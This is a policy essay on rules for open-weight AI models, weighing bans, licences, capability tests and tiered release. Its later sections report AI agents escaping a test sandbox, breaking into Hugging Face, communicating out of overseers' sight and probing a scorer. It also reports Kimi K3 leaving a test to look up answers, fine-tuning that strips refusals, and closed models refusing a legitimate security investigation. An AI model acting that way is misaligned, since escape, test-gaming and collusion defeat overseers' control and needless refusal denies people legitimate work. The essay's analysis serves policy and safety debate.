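A ban forbids people to publish or use a whole class of models. A licensing rule requires developers to get permission before publishing. A capability test measures whether a model can do particular dangerous things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and only models above a threshold face further conditions. A limit on hosting lets the developer publish the model but controls the cloud companies that run it for everyone else.

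The ban on Chinese open models that the Trump administration considered in July 2026 came closest to what Wightman warned about, though it would not have covered American and European releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. How much this resembled a licence would depend on how often officials used the power to block.

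An objection to one of these rules may not apply to another. Researchers who need the weights to study a model have a strong objection to a ban, but a hosting limit would still let a university download the weights and run them on its own machines. The cost of a licence could keep small developers out, whereas a test with a high threshold would exempt nearly all of them. A hosting limit wouldn't stop a criminal group that has enough hardware to run a model itself. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

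### The critics' case

The critics below were not responding to Wightman, and most don't want to shut down open AI. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest technical account of the dangers. Its 22 authors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Hugging Face.

Developers of closed models usually add filters that block harmful requests and answers, but anyone running a downloaded copy of an open model can leave such filters out. Developers also train the model itself to refuse, but further training can undo this. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning will remove any model's safeguards, so developers can only make removing them more laborious. People have already published thousands of versions of open text models with the refusals removed.

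A developer can't take back an open release, either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

The developer also cannot check who is using the copies or look for signs of misuse, whereas a company selling access through an API can. This makes it hard to count how often people misuse open weights.

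Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. These models are much less capable than the systems most proposed laws target, so a rule with a high capability threshold would not cover them.

### Anthropic's position

Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position in a July 2026 reply to the industry letter on open weights. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, possibly in secret, a risk that does not depend on whether anyone publishes weights. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will act against their developers' intentions. He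 thinks open weights may increase these two risks more than closed ones do, for much the same reasons as Casper and colleagues. But he sees no use in stopping American businesses from running Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

Amodei asked instead for mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. This would work only if China took part, which he thinks is possible because China has its own reasons to fear AI-assisted biological weapons. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

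He disputed the letter's claim that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. This is a good reason not to generalise from software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within days. He admitted that he was describing a possibility, and wanted tests to settle it.

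A test that treats open and closed models alike could still affect them very differently. If a closed model is good at hacking, its developer can add filters, vet customers and still release it. The developer of an open model can't rely on those measures, so the model itself has to be incapable of the dangerous task. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei didn't directly address what should happen then. If such models failed the test, mandatory testing would become a ban on the best open models, and Wightman's objection would apply to it after all.

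Alexander worries about AI catastrophe but is neutral on a ban. He would wait, because he believes that open weights could decide whether people own the AI they depend on, and that governments will act quickly after the first serious AI-assisted crime. He concedes that the plan's main weakness is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no small attack to warn of a large one. Another problem is that a ban passed after the first attack wouldn't recall the model the attacker used.

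### Release in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers should decide how openly to release a model based on its tested risk. Most models would remain available to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, after vetting similar to that used by medical databases such as the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without getting a copy.

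At present each developer sets its own standard. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned one to perform malicious tasks, to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. It concluded that the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than those already available. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

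Tiers would preserve more research than a ban, but one approved researcher could turn a restricted release into an open one by leaking a copy. The scheme also needs thresholds that developers and governments have not agreed on. Özcan and her co-authors acknowledge that the most capable models may eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Much of the loss Wightman feared would then occur even without a ban on open source AI.

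### What outsiders can examine

The critics accept that openness has safety benefits. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier. Outsiders can also test open models quickly. Less than four weeks after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026) compared Moonshot's own filtered service with a copy of the weights that another company hosted without the filter. Nobody could do this with a closed model unless its developer cooperated.

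Developers of closed models sometimes let outsiders investigate, on terms the developers set. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two staff members of the non-profit evaluator METR and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR added that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from cuts marked in the text.

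The investigators also saw things that open weights would not have shown them, so Wightman's comparison needs some adjusting. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, some of them from a prototype it never intended to release. People can use published weights to study the published model, but not to learn what a company is doing with its unreleased models, which may be more dangerous. Outsiders therefore need some right to inspect companies even if plenty of open models exist.

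### Marginal risk and the 2024 report

Supporters of open release also argue that governments should judge it by its marginal risk, because withholding weights achieves little if a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or by tricking a closed model. The US government considered this question in the report that followed Biden's executive order.

The NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, published the report in July 2024. It weighed three options: restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring them while preparing to act, and simply promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring and advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time". It admitted that it could offer little insight into future models. Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits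 was "extremely difficult". People who cite the report in favour of open weights are right about what it recommended, but the recommendation was explicitly provisional.

Open models have since become much better at hacking, and governments have started collecting the kind of evidence the NTIA asked for. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot's planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and nobody was trying to stop the intruder.

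In a separate test on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading closed models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

Judged by ability alone, K3 added little to the danger that closed models already posed. But the institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. An attacker may get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that usually refuses. The institutes' figures don't measure marginal risk, because testers would have to compare what an attacker could get from K3 with what the attacker could get from the closed models, including by tricking them.

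American policy has changed less than the models have. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the United States was relying on procurement bans and technical defences. In early December the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, was still asking lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The next restriction could come from China, which in October proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. If officials treated publishing a capable model as an export, the rules could reach the companies that make most of the best open models.

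### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, offers a rare measurement of how a precaution affects an open release. During training, the company found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage of training. For the released version, it removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

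Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. A version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing the material therefore took away fewer than ten of the roughly 57 points the new model would otherwise have gained over K3.

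This is probably because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Casper and colleagues had already listed as an unsolved problem for data filtering. They found that filtering worked better for whole scientific domains, including knowledge relevant to biological weapons, although one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss had been ineffective. Filtering may therefore be more useful against the biological attacks Amodei described than against hacking.

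Moonshot's result doesn't show whether the release was safe. The 81% describes the model as published, which a hostile user could fine-tune on the missing material. The score also depends on the test. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, which come with source code and a short hint, but it never managed to run its own code in the institutes' browser test. Since Moonshot acted voluntarily, the case also doesn't show how a developer would respond to a legal requirement.

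AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help more organisations check their own software. Under this marginal-risk argument, anything closed companies release later becomes acceptable for open release, however dangerous it is, so dangerous abilities in open models are delayed but not limited.

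### The Hugging Face break-in

The weights of the models that carried out the July break-in had never been public. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased prototype, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied their test environment with packages, used it to reach the internet and got into Hugging Face's production database. METR counted about 1,200 agents that communicated on a message board although they were supposed to be isolated, and about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

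No restriction on open releases would have prevented this. A general requirement to test models before release would not have prevented it either, since OpenAI's models escaped during such a test. A law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities also needs to require better containment.

Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to investigate its security incident after closed models refused much of the work. Fortune (2026) identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

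This is a strong argument against banning Chinese models, since GLM-5.2 is one, but a much weaker argument against a capability test, which GLM-5.2 might well have passed given how far it trailed the leading models at hacking. Closed developers can also solve part of the problem by approving defenders in advance, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for this after the attack. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

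Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded more broadly that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, which is close to Wightman's third claim. The incident supports him on secrecy but is poor evidence for publishing weights. OpenAI could deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and cut off its own researchers' access. If the weights had been public, it could have done nothing about other people's copies, and anyone with enough hardware could have directed the model at a target of their choice. Open models can misbehave in a similar way. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

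The break-in prompted a bill in Congress that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. No open developer could guarantee a full shutdown, as was also the case with California's SB 1047. If lawmakers came to expect every powerful model to have an off switch, a failure by a closed developer could lead to rules that only open developers could not meet.

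### How much of the comparison anyone has measured

Researchers have measured much of what contributes to the risk from open models. They have scored the models' hacking skills, shown that users can remove safeguards and, in Moonshot's case, quantified one precaution. They have not established how many attacks happened only because weights were public. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warned against taking this as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is some evidence about the safety of the models of that time, but those were much weaker than K3.1 Pro.

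The harms of restriction are even harder to quantify. There are individual examples of outsiders learning something from open weights, and of customers losing access to a closed model. But there is no estimate of how many dangerous faults outsiders would miss without the weights, or of how much harm would follow if a few companies controlled the best AI. Wightman's long-term forecast of a "much bigger" threat requires both to be large, so it is a judgement, as is the opposite forecast.

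Better records of attacks would help with the first half of the comparison, though even a well-equipped victim may not know what kind of model the attacker used. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it couldn't tell whether the model was closed or open. OpenAI supplied the answer five days later. If the attacker had been running a downloaded model, perhaps no developer could have done so.
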